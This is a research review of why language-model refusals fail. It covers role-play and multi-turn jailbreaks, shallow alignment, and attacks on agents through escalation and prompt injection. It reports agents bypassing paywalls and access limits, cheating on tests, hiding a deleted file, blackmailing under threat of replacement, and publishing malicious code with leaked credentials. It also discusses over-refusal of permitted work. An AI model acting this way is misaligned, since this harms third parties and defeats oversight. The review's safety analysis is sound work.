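- A well-known role-play prompt lowered the refusal signal and left the harm signal intact.
- Requests rewritten by another language model lowered the harm signal but raised the refusal signal.
- Requests disguised as code lowered both, and looked much like harmless prompts.

Competing objectives would predict the role-play pattern, and mismatched generalisation would predict the code pattern. The rewritten requests fit neither account neatly, because the model complied even though its refusal signal was active. Some other part of the computation must also affect the reply.

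### What role-play changes

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) took 920 harmful requests from the public benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench and wrote a harmless counterpart to each, on the same topic and in the same form. They put both versions into four role-play wrappers and tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. The models refused 41% to 99% of the plain harmful requests, depending on the model and benchmark, but averaged over the wrappers, they refused at most about 10% of the wrapped ones.

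They then measured how much of the difference between harmful and harmless requests survived the wrapping. If $\mathbf r$ is the average difference in activations for clean prompts and $\boldsymbol\delta$ is the same difference for wrapped prompts, the surviving share is

$$\rho=\frac{\boldsymbol\delta\cdot\mathbf r}{\|\mathbf r\|^2}=\frac{\|\boldsymbol\delta\|}{\|\mathbf r\|}\cos(\boldsymbol\delta,\mathbf r)$$

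A value of 1 means the difference is as strong as before along the original direction, and 0 means none of it remains there. The measure multiplies a figure for the size of the difference by one for how far it has turned. For Llama on AdvBench, these figures were about 0.99 and 0.81 at the request, giving 0.80. At the tokens that open the assistant's turn, just before the first word of the reply, they were 0.29 and 0.47, giving about 0.14 (the product is approximate because the researchers averaged over layers).

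The table gives the range of $\rho$ across Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 for requests the models refused in plain form. Qwen3 is missing because it never refused a wrapped request.

| Benchmark | Refusal after wrapping | At the request | At the start of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Lost | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| AdvBench | Kept | 0.74–0.83 | 0.26–0.30 |
| HarmBench | Lost | 0.79–0.85 | 0.17–0.25 |
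| HarmBench | Kept | 0.76–0.85 | 0.35–0.40 |

The harm signal at the request was about equally strong whether or not the model went on to refuse, but the signal at the start of the reply was clearly weaker when the refusal disappeared. Chowdhury and colleagues call this *safety-relay attenuation*, meaning that the model detects the harm but less of that information reaches the start of the reply.

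These models process text from left to right, so anything in the wrapper after the request can't change the activations at the request. A strong signal at the request is therefore partly guaranteed. The start of the reply provides better evidence, because the signal there differed between cases where the model still refused and cases where it no longer did. This gap persisted when the researchers used a common reference direction and excluded small groups.

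### Which parts of the wrapper matter

Chowdhury and colleagues divided each wrapper into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions about the task, and tested all eight combinations. In the three models from the table, harmful compliance averaged 13.9% without a wrapper. The persona alone raised it by 3.7 percentage points, the scenario alone by 5.4 and the instructions alone by 12.5. All three together raised it to 80.2%.

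This is far more than the separate effects would suggest, even when measured in odds. Alone, the parts multiplied the odds of harmful compliance by about 1.3, 1.5 and 2.2. If the effects were independent, all three together would multiply the odds by

$$1.3\times1.5\times2.2\approx 4.4$$

and harmful compliance would reach about 41%. In fact the odds rose by a factor of about 25. Averaging over models and wrappers distorts odds somewhat, but the simple picture in which each piece of context adds its own fixed push seems not to hold for role-play.

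A language model labelled the replies and marked about 16% of them as uncertain in the full four-model data. The large effects of adding the scenario to the instructions, and the instructions to the scenario, would hold even if all of those uncertain labels were wrong in the least favourable way, but the finding that the two reinforce each other might not.

### Changing the reply by changing activations

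The measurements so far are correlations, so Chowdhury and colleagues tested for causes by editing the activations at the start of the reply while leaving the prompt unchanged. In one experiment, they added back the part of the harm signal that role-play had removed. With the best setting for each wrapper, Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 again refused 71% to 100% of the requests they had refused when asked plainly but answered under role-play. Weakening the same signal on plain requests made the models refuse less. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers built and tested the edits on the same requests.

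They tested another set of edits on 258 requests that they had not used to choose the settings. Each edit moved the activations towards their average for prompts that lacked one part of the wrapper. When the wrapper had no persona, cancelling the scenario's effect this way reduced harmful compliance by 13 to 72 points across the four models, and cancelling the instructions' effect reduced it by 11 to 35 points. The results were much less consistent when the wrapper included a persona.

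The edits were also imprecise, since cancelling the scenario's effect raised refusals of the harmless counterparts by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reported a similar problem with another kind of jailbreak. In a small model, a monitor could read the harm signal almost perfectly, but strengthening that signal also caused widespread over-refusal. Detecting harm from activations is evidently easier than repairing refusals by changing those activations.

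Patching gave a more precise result in Llama. The researchers took three *attention heads*, small units that let one token draw on information from earlier ones, and replaced their outputs with those from the same request without the scenario. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6), while patching random groups of heads produced no comparable drop. Refusals of wrapped harmless requests barely changed, but only 14% of the model's replies to them had been useful before the edit, so this is weak evidence that the edit preserves helpfulness.

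The function of these heads is still unclear. Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that the heads distinguish acting out a scenario from analysing it, but the effect also varied with the wording of the analysis instruction. They failed to establish a chain of influence from the selected heads to later components, and they did not show that the heads work by changing the harm signal they had measured.

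The study has other limits. Of the 258 test requests, 230 had appeared in the team's earlier analyses, and humans did not check a representative sample of the final labels. In the main comparison, the clean prompts included a short default system message that the wrapped prompts lacked. Gemma doesn't accept system messages, so its prompts differed only in the wrapper, and it showed the same pattern.

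This is the most direct evidence so far that a model can recognise harm and comply anyway. It supports the competing-objectives account but doesn't prove it, because nobody has measured a separate drive to help that overrides refusal. Safety training may not have taught these models to refuse when they recognise harm during role-play. That would be mismatched generalisation in the refusing step, while recognition still worked.

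### Why the first words matter so much

The edits at the start of the reply fit an older idea, the *shallow-alignment hypothesis*, which Zhao and colleagues credit to Qi and colleagues (2024). It holds that refusal training mostly changes the first few words of a reply. A model writes one token at a time, so the distance between the trained model and the reference model is a sum over tokens:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

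where $y_{<t}$ stands for the words already written. If the hypothesis is right, then for harmful requests most of this sum comes from the first few terms. After that, the trained model continues much as the reference model would.

Suppose a model begins 99% of its replies to harmful requests with a refusal, and gives harmful help in 90% of the replies that begin cooperatively. Overall, it gives harmful help 0.9% of the time. If a context makes half the replies begin cooperatively, the rate rises to 45%, although the model's behaviour after the first words hasn't changed.

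Experiments that fix the opening words of the model's reply support this. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, found that supplying a cooperative opening raised compliance with harmful requests by an average of 44 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B. They also cite work in which larger reasoning models partly resisted generic openings but not openings tailored to the model.

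The harm signal doesn't necessarily vanish once a model starts to comply. In *HARC*, the harm and refusal signals both returned strongly while the model was writing its replies to the role-play prompt and the rewritten requests, but too late to stop it from complying. Training on recovery examples is meant to teach models to stop partway through such replies.

The hypothesis explains why a small change to the first words of a reply has large consequences, but not what causes that change. In a long conversation, the model has a new chance to refuse at the start of each reply.

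### Does the surrounding text distract the model?

One possible cause is that a long wrapper draws the model's attention away from the harmful request, so the request has less influence on the reply. Gautam and colleagues tested this idea, which they call *wrapper leakage*, in three experiments.

The study started with 200 harmful requests, four kinds of jailbreak wrapper and two harmless wrappers. For each model, it kept only the requests that the model refused without a wrapper, which left 198 for Qwen2.5-7B, 130 for Llama-3.1-8B and 32 for Mistral-7B. The jailbreak wrappers shifted attention from the request to the surrounding text, but by about the same amount whether the model complied or refused. Several other measures of attention also didn't distinguish compliance from refusal.

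The next experiment used 100 sampled replies to a single wrapped prompt from each of three models, so any difference in outcome between a model's replies came from random sampling. Probes on the activations at the first, third, fifth and tenth tokens of the reply predicted compliance well in Llama and Gemma-3-12B, but less well in Mistral, whose outcomes were lopsided. By the third or fifth token, however, the model may already have written an apology or an agreement, and the probe may only be detecting those words. The result shows that the outcome can be predicted early in the reply, which fits shallow alignment, but it doesn't identify the cause.

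Finally, they changed the attention heads themselves. Scaling the heads' outputs up or down had weak and inconsistent effects, but switching off a few carefully chosen heads reduced harmful compliance much more and left behaviour on harmless prompts close to normal.

The simple version of the hypothesis failed, but some attention heads still matter, which agrees with the patching result in Llama. The output of a few heads seems to matter more than how much attention the wrapper receives overall. Machine-optimised strings may work differently, since *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) found that the flow of information from the added text to the start of the reply drives their success.

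### What a long conversation does to the harm signal

Role-play prompts state the harmful request openly, but a conversation that escalates gradually may never do so. The evidence from these gradual conversations suggests that the model fails to recognise the harm.

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied five conversations in which the Crescendo attack had succeeded. They used Llama-3-8B and a version with *circuit breakers*, a fine-tuning method that disrupts the activations behind harmful replies. They kept the final harmful reply in each conversation fixed and varied how many of the preceding turns the model could read.

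The researchers trained probes on 2,400 harmless and 2,400 harmful single exchanges. The probes classified held-out tokens from this dataset with over 99% accuracy. On the final replies, the probes marked fewer tokens as harmful when the researchers included more of the conversation. Adding just one earlier exchange usually reduced the share sharply. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct harmful request, the probes rated the same reply as much more harmful.

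This could explain why the circuit breakers did so little against Crescendo attacks, since they respond only when activations look harmful. Their developers reported that they cut the success of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to an average of 3.8%. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time against the model with circuit breakers, compared with 64.2% against the original model.

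The researchers also tested whether the model's earlier replies mattered. Hiding those replies from the final one made the final reply look more harmful in some conversations but made little difference in others. Putting the whole conversation into a single user message hardly changed the results. If precedent affects the harm signal, it seems to do so through the content of the earlier text, regardless of who wrote it.

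Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may not measure what they appear to. Activations at a reply's tokens also carry information about the text before them, so a blunt request might make any reply look more harmful. The probes would then mainly be detecting whether someone had asked openly for something harmful. The study also covers only five successful attacks on two versions of one small model, and without failed attacks for comparison, it can't show that the weaker signal caused compliance.

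If the finding holds, it favours mismatched generalisation as the explanation for this kind of attack, meaning that safety training on single requests doesn't carry over to harm spread across several turns. It might also help explain the medical conversations in *TAF-MED*, where models gave in to reframed questions, although nobody has examined those models' activations.

### From small open models to leading ones

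These experiments require access to a model's weights, so outside researchers can't run them on Claude, GPT or Gemini. Most of the models studied have 7 to 14 billion parameters and date from 2023 to 2025.

Chowdhury and colleagues also checked one larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, with a single wrapper. Among requests that the model refused when plain but answered harmfully when wrapped, the surviving harm signal was 0.74 at the request and 0.07 at the start of the reply. When the model still refused the wrapped request, the signal at the start of the reply was 0.17. The internal pattern was similar to that of the 8-billion-parameter version, but the larger model still refused 64.8% of the wrapped requests, compared with 8.5% for the smaller one, though the two figures come from different judges.

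Fixed jailbreak templates almost never work on leading models such as Claude Fable 5, so a researcher using them would find few cases where refusal failed to analyse. The adaptive attacks that do succeed may depend on different weaknesses.

A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens between reading a request and answering it, so the decision to refuse may come much later than the point these studies examined. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-14B still gave harmful help with 91% of wrapped AdvBench requests, compared with 97% without it. But the researchers took their measurements before the reasoning began, so those measurements don't show whether the harm signal recovered during it.

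## How pressure to finish a task weakens refusals in agents

After reading a user's request, an agent may open files, run code and send messages for hours, and at any step the right action may be to stop. *Task-completion pressure* is the pull towards finishing an assigned task when the agent should stop or decline. Training contributes to this pull because much of it rewards finished tasks.

### When an agent should stop

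Some tasks are harmful from the start, and the agent should refuse them before doing anything. For example, NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 more open to misuse when they operated a computer through its graphical interface, and that they sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. Such misuse requires a user with a harmful aim, and it counts as a jailbreak if operating a computer leads the model to give help that it was trained to refuse.

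Other tasks begin harmlessly and turn harmful midway. An office assistant might summarise a confidential report for an employee, who then asks it to send the report to an outsider. This is a jailbreak by gradual escalation if the employee planned it, or prompt injection if the instruction to send the report was instead hidden in a file. There may also be no attacker, as when the employee had permission at the start of the task and doesn't know that it has since expired.

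The easiest way to do a harmless task can also break a rule. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* describes a case in which Claude requested an access token and used it to query a dashboard of vote counts whose data is normally sold. The counts were public totals, and Claude did not access voter registration records. Nobody had tried to make it misbehave, so this was not a jailbreak. Claude should have declined that one step and reported that it could not get the data.

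Refusal training that pairs harmful requests with refusals suits tasks that are harmful from the start much better than it suits harmful shortcuts an agent might take during a harmless task, because in the second case the conversation contains no harmful request to refuse.

### A benchmark for tasks that turn harmful

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as agents in 35 simulated workplace scenarios. In one, a finance analyst asks for a summary of a confidential quarterly report. The agent can search for, read, summarise and share files, and can check for a manager's approval. Company policy lets finance staff read the report but requires a manager's approval before anyone sends it outside the company.

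A language model plays the user. In many runs it starts with legitimate requests, then works towards a forbidden action and adapts to the agent's replies. Other attacks arrive through documents, tool results or stored memory. Asif and colleagues defined 22 families of attack and paired each with the scenarios that had the necessary tools and policies. This produced more than 2,500 runs, averaging 14.7 turns.

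Each run ends in one of five ways: the agent finishes a permitted task, refuses a forbidden one, carries out a forbidden action, refuses something permitted, or a technical failure cuts the run short.

Wherever possible, the scoring is based on what happened in the simulated workplace. Sharing the report counts as a violation even if the agent's reply is cautious, but a claim to have shared it does not count on its own if the file's permissions are unchanged. Language models judge only what the workplace records cannot settle, and people review the doubtful cases. This avoids some of the judging errors that affect tests of chat models.

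The table shows seven of the 13 models. The first three columns of figures cover runs with an attack, and the last covers harmless runs.

| Model | Refused at first | Post-refusal failure rate | Unsafe overall | Permitted tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 5% | 2% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 8% | 4% | 72% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74% | 10% | 7% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 16% | 12% | 89% |
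| GPT-4o | 57% | 27% | 22% | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36% | 47% | 41% | 69% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 20% | 60% | 58% | 61% |

Mistral Large 3 carried out forbidden actions in 58% of the attacks and also refused 33% of permitted tasks. A model can therefore refuse too many permitted tasks and still carry out forbidden actions, so a high refusal rate is weak evidence of good judgement.

Some of these figures contradict each other. Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly refused first in 76% of runs and later gave way in 8% of those, or about 6% of all runs, but its total unsafe rate is listed as 4%. The figures for the three GPT-5.6 models have the same problem. Llama-3.3-70B is listed as finishing 97% of permitted tasks and over-refusing 10%, which adds up to 107% even though each run has a single outcome. Asif and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The gap between Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large 3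 is far too large for such errors to explain, but gaps of a few points are not reliable.

### Why a first refusal may not last

Models that refused more often at first also failed less often after refusing. The 13 models rank in almost the same order on both measures, with only Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna swapping places. A model's first refusals are therefore a good guide to how it compares with other models on the same test.

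A model's results in one setting are a poor guide to how often its refusals will last in another. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also tested on the medical conversations in *TAF-MED*. Both began safely about as often there as in *BLINDSPOT*, but their post-refusal failure rates were about six times as high. This may be because the workplace agents had the relevant policy in their context throughout, whereas the medical models had to infer that the earlier refusal still applied.

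A first refusal also reveals little about whether a particular run will end safely. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in 41% of its attacked runs, and 17% of all its attacked runs were ones in which it refused first and failed later. The other 24% must have failed without an initial refusal, and 64% of its runs had no initial refusal, so the failure rate in that group was

$$\frac{41-17}{100-36}=\frac{24}{64}\approx 38\%$$

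That is lower than the 47% for runs that began with a refusal. For Mistral Large 3, the same calculation gives 58%, against 60% after a refusal. These figures are rough because the data are inconsistent, but they don't suggest that an initial refusal protected the rest of the run. A refusal may mainly indicate that the user has reached the dangerous request. Runs without one include some where the attack never got that far, or where the agent ignored it and kept working.

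A refusal also applies only to the current request. When the user returns with a new justification or claims that a manager has agreed, the model has to decide again, with more text in its context. Asif and colleagues measured the effect of users adapting to the agent's replies by comparing their usual simulated user with one that could not see the agent's previous reply. Adaptation raised the unsafe rate from 25% to 41% for Haiku 4.5, from 37% to 58% for Mistral Large 3 and from 1% to 4% for Opus 4.6.

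Adaptation multiplied the odds of failure by about two to three for 12 of the 13 models. The factor for Opus 4.6 was about four, but its failure rates are so low that rounding makes this figure uncertain. As with the published jailbreak prompts that Pal tested, the factor varied far less between models than the failure rates did.

The effect of longer runs is harder to interpret. Haiku 4.5 failed in 12% of runs limited to one turn and 33% of runs limited to eight. Eight independent tries with a 12% chance of failure each would produce at least one failure 64% of the time, so the increase does not by itself show that refusals weakened. Repeating whole runs also had a modest effect. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3% of scenario-attack combinations in a single run and on 11% in at least one of ten runs. If failures were independent across runs, the second figure would be about 26%, so they seem to cluster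 in certain combinations.

Asif and colleagues also compared a text-only version of the test with the full version, in which the agent's actions have lasting effects. Haiku 4.5's unsafe rate was 30% in the text-only version and 41% in the full version, while Mistral Large 3's was 44% and 58%. This suggests that models refuse less reliably when they can act, but the text-only version may also have offered fewer ways to fail, since some attacks depend on details like an expired approval. Because a persistent user drives many of the attacks, *BLINDSPOT* can't separate the effect of pressure to finish the task from that of pressure by the user.

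### Breaking rules without an attacker

Cases with no attacker remove the pressure from a hostile user. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee
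- using link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages

In most of the cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact, but *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company does not say how many incidents occurred, how many transcripts it reviewed or what share of runs was affected. The cases show that agents sometimes break rules on real websites without anyone pushing them to, but not how often this happens or whether the same agent would have stopped if the goal had mattered less.

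AISI, the UK institute, measured how often models cheat in cybersecurity tests where they have to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated system. It counted an attempt as cheating if the model went beyond the scope of the task or broke the rules to reach its goal. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five models tested did so. According to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, the rate ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). In one run, a configuration error had made the task impossible, but the model kept looking for a solution and ran code that contacted internet services outside AISI's systems.

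Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, went further, taking unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of AISI's 43 runs. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards against cyber misuse were off. Unsanctioned actions may be more common in these tests than in everyday work, because the model's task is to break into systems.

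The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, covers more ordinary tasks. Its cheating test runs 20 models through 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which each model cheats. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, or reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

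Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Since all the models faced the same scenarios, the difference must come from the models or the software around them. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs, so even models from one developer can differ greatly. The lowest rates are based on little evidence, though, because there were only 25 scenarios. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the others would average 0.8%.

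A model could decline every request for help with a weapon and still delete another team's file to finish a job, so cheating rates don't measure refusal. Gray Swan tests resistance to jailbreaks separately. A single attack on Gemini 4 Neon succeeded 5.7% of the time for chemical weapons and 6.2% of the time for biological weapons.

### Experiments that change the goal

To show that the goal itself leads agents to take harmful shortcuts, researchers would have to keep the obstacle and the shortcut the same and change only how strongly the instructions emphasize success. Chowdhury and colleagues' role-play experiment came close. Adding task instructions raised harmful compliance more than adding a persona or a scenario did, but those instructions changed both what the model had to produce and how much pressure it was under.

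In a 2025 Anthropic study, some models placed in simulated companies resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets. According to The Jerusalem Post, the models were most likely to misbehave when they faced replacement or a direct conflict between assigned goals. They often did so despite direct commands not to. This is evidence that conflict matters, but the threat of replacement differs from the pressure of an unfinished task. The study also looked at whether there was a conflict, not how strong the goal was.

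Another approach is to look for signs of pressure inside the model. Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated* describes an experiment on an unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activations that grew stronger under pressure and made blackmail and cheating more likely. They labelled it "desperation", though this does not establish that the model felt anything. If the same pattern appears when ordinary tasks become impossible, researchers could use it to measure task-completion pressure in a way that doesn't depend on how the instructions are worded.

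### Did the agents miss the harm?

Like a chat model, an agent may carry on with a harmful task because it missed the harm or because it gave more weight to finishing the task. Clearer signs of harm should stop an agent that missed it, but should have much less effect on one that recognised it and continued anyway.

In September 2026, Anthropic tested whether pressure to finish a task weakens agents' refusals, after Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

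The Decoder reports that the model, in its written reasoning, described publishing the package as "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that the internet it could reach was simulated, and uploaded the package.

Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions barely changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that were given individual tool results without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the results came from a real system.

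So the model could recognise the signs, but did so less reliably while working on the task. The goal, or something else in the long context, seems to have affected how it interpreted the evidence. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and describes the willingness to continue despite possible harm as recklessness. Simply missing the harm doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because moderately clearer evidence should then have changed the model's actions. Nor is it fully explained by the goal outweighing any harm, since the model should then have continued even when the evidence was unambiguous.

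In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly concluded that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise covered it because the company had the same name as the fictional target. It went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. A third model, used for internal research, stopped after identifying its target as real, but it continued the attack in most reruns, so its stopping may have been luck.

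These experiments are the best available test of the two explanations, but they cover only a handful of transcripts from a company studying its own models. The models were also assigned to attack a target, so they had no reason to refuse at the start. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use and has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to investigate.

In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. In the 2025 study of simulated companies, by contrast, Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real. A model's statements about whether it is being tested therefore don't reliably predict what it will do.

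An agent that refuses to share a file has usually recognised something wrong with the request. If it later shares the file because the user claims to have approval, it may be giving in to pressure or it may have wrongly accepted the claim. The failures in *BLINDSPOT* fit both explanations. Comparing how agents respond to a false claim of approval and to an equally insistent message that gives no new reason would help to separate the two.

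### How training for usefulness changes refusals

Developers often fine-tune a chat model on examples from a particular field, which can weaken its refusals even when the examples are harmless. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested whether this effect depends on the training objective. They fine-tuned five open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity, then tried five kinds of jailbreak on them.

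Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on such examples contains no signal about harmful requests, so any change in refusals is a side effect. Another method, ORPO, adds a comparison between a safe reply $y^+$ and an unsafe reply $y^-$ to the same prompt $x$. In the form that Vennemeyer and colleagues give, training minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SFT}}-\lambda\log\sigma(\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\log p_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\log p_\theta(y^-\mid x)$$

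where $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, $p_\theta$ is the model's probability for a reply and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the comparison. $\Delta$ is the logarithm of the odds of the safe reply over the unsafe one. The model therefore learns the task while training keeps pushing those odds up.

Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for a bad behaviour to some of the training prompts, so that the model links the behaviour to the request. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that this may also keep the model from learning that it should answer every prompt.

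Vennemeyer and colleagues report that the choice of training objective made little difference to jailbreak success up to about 50,000 tokens of training, but that the methods diverged at 200,000 tokens and above. Vulnerability grew fastest under ordinary fine-tuning and DPO, which learns from pairs of replies. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics, jailbreaks succeeded 8.7% of the time on a Llama model trained with ORPO and 9.3% of the time on one trained with inoculation prompting. The ORPO model was slightly less vulnerable but solved far fewer of the mathematics problems, 60.0% compared with 73.5%.

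The averages give weaker support to the claim that the training objective matters. Across all jailbreaks and amounts of training on mathematics, the success rate was 6.8% for ORPO, 8.5% for ordinary fine-tuning and 9.1% for DPO. In the other three fields, all six methods fell between 10.8% and 12.4%, a difference within the margin of error. Averaging over small and large amounts of training could hide differences that appear only late in training, but the curves that show this most clearly for mathematics cover only one jailbreak. ORPO and DPO also trained on unsafe replies as examples to avoid, so they differed from ordinary fine-tuning in their data as well as their objective.

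The penalty for moving away from the reference model had the highest average attack success rate on mathematics, at 11.5%. This is odd, because such a penalty should preserve the original refusals, and Vennemeyer and colleagues say it did limit the damage. Their printed formula also subtracts the penalty from the loss, which would reward the model for moving away from the reference. This may be a misprint, but together with the high average it leaves the benefit of the penalty in doubt.

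None of these models were agents or were rewarded for completing tasks. A November 2025 Anthropic paper, described in IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, provides evidence on that kind of training. An experimental model trained in real coding environments learned to cheat for reward, then began to cooperate with malicious actors without being trained to. If this happens more widely, training that rewards cheating could also weaken refusals of openly harmful requests.

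Training for task success does not necessarily make biased reasoning more common. Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause. Transcripts from reinforcement learning contained examples, but these did not become more common as training went on. Adding more training environments designed to teach good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, and Anthropic thinks this may partly explain why its newer models do better.

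## Training a model to answer the same way across contexts

A model that refuses a harmful request when asked directly but answers it inside a role-play can already produce the right reply. In *consistency training*, the developer uses that reply to train the model to treat the role-play prompt as it treats the direct one. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of this method, one that works on the model's replies and one that works on its activations.

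### One question, two prompts

Suppose the clean prompt asks for the capital of Australia. In the wrapped prompt, the user says they're fairly sure it's Sydney, then asks the same question. The remark shouldn't change the answer, but models often go along with a user's stated opinion, a tendency known as *sycophancy*.

The output version is *bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT), which Irpan and colleagues took from earlier work on sycophancy. It has three steps:

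1. The model answers the clean prompt, say with "Canberra".
2. The developer attaches that answer to the wrapped prompt.
3. Fine-tuning changes the weights so that the model gives "Canberra" in reply to the wrapped prompt.

If $x$ is the clean prompt, $\tilde x$ the wrapped one and $y$ the answer from the model before training, $\pi_{\theta_0}$, then step 3 minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{BCT}}=-\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid\tilde x,y_{<t}),\qquad y\sim\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)$$

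This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. If "Canberra" were a single token with a probability of 0.3 after the wrapped prompt, the loss would be about 1.2. Raising the probability to 0.9 would cut the loss to about 0.1.

For jailbreaks, the clean prompt is a plain harmful request, and the answer to match is the model's own refusal. In the earlier worked example, a context multiplied the odds of compliance by 20, which cut the refusal rate from 86% to 23%. Consistency training is meant to reduce that factor to 1. If it fully succeeded, the refusal rate would return to 86% but go no higher, because the method has no separate standard for a good reply.

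### Matching activations instead of replies

*Activation consistency training* (ACT) never shows the model a reply. It trains the activations on the wrapped prompt to match those that the original model had on the clean prompt:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{ACT}}=\frac{1}{|L|\,|S|}\sum_{l\in L}\sum_{t\in S}\big\|h_{\theta,l,t}(\tilde x)-h_{\theta_0,l,t}(x)\big\|^2$$

Here $h_{\theta,l,t}$ is the list of activations at layer $l$ and token $t$, $L$ is the set of layers, and $S$ is the set of tokens in the ending that the two prompts share. The activations on the clean prompt stay fixed as a target. If a list had only two numbers, $(1,3)$ on the wrapped prompt and $(2,1)$ on the clean one, its contribution would be $1^2+2^2=5$.

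The loss covers only the shared ending because the wrapper's words have no counterpart in the clean prompt. In early experiments, training at all token positions made the model's behaviour diverge. In the Australia example, the shared ending is the whole question. The model reads from left to right, so the earlier remark about Sydney affects the activations at the question, and training can undo that effect. If the remark came after the question, the prompts might share only their closing markers, leaving ACT very little to match. Irpan and colleagues therefore expected ACT to be weaker against jailbreaks that add text at the end, though ACT still made those jailbreaks less successful.

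An initial experiment tested whether matching activations could work by copying the clean activations into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it read wrapped questions. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying activations at a single layer achieved only 65%, so ACT trains every layer.

### Why fresh answers help

Developers often reuse old sets of example replies. Training on these replies teaches an outdated policy if the rules have changed since someone wrote them, and it can make the new model less capable if they came from a weaker model. Consistency training avoids both problems by using answers generated by the model about to be trained. Once the developer has trained the model on a new refusal policy, the next set of answers will reflect it.

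The second problem can be severe. In the sycophancy experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash initially scored 90.3% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Training it on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, cut the score to 66.4%, while training it on its own answers cut the score only to 89.1%.

### Results on jailbreaks

For the jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues wrapped requests from HarmBench in several kinds of jailbreak and kept the pairs where the model refused the clean prompt but answered the wrapped one. This left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. They compared BCT and ACT with two baselines. DPO trained the model to prefer its reply to the clean prompt over its reply to the wrapped one, and ordinary fine-tuning used replies from the previous generation of models.

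Each cell below gives the attack success rate, then the share of harmless requests the model answered. Both are percentages averaged over two test sets. The harmless requests were chosen to look harmful, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals.

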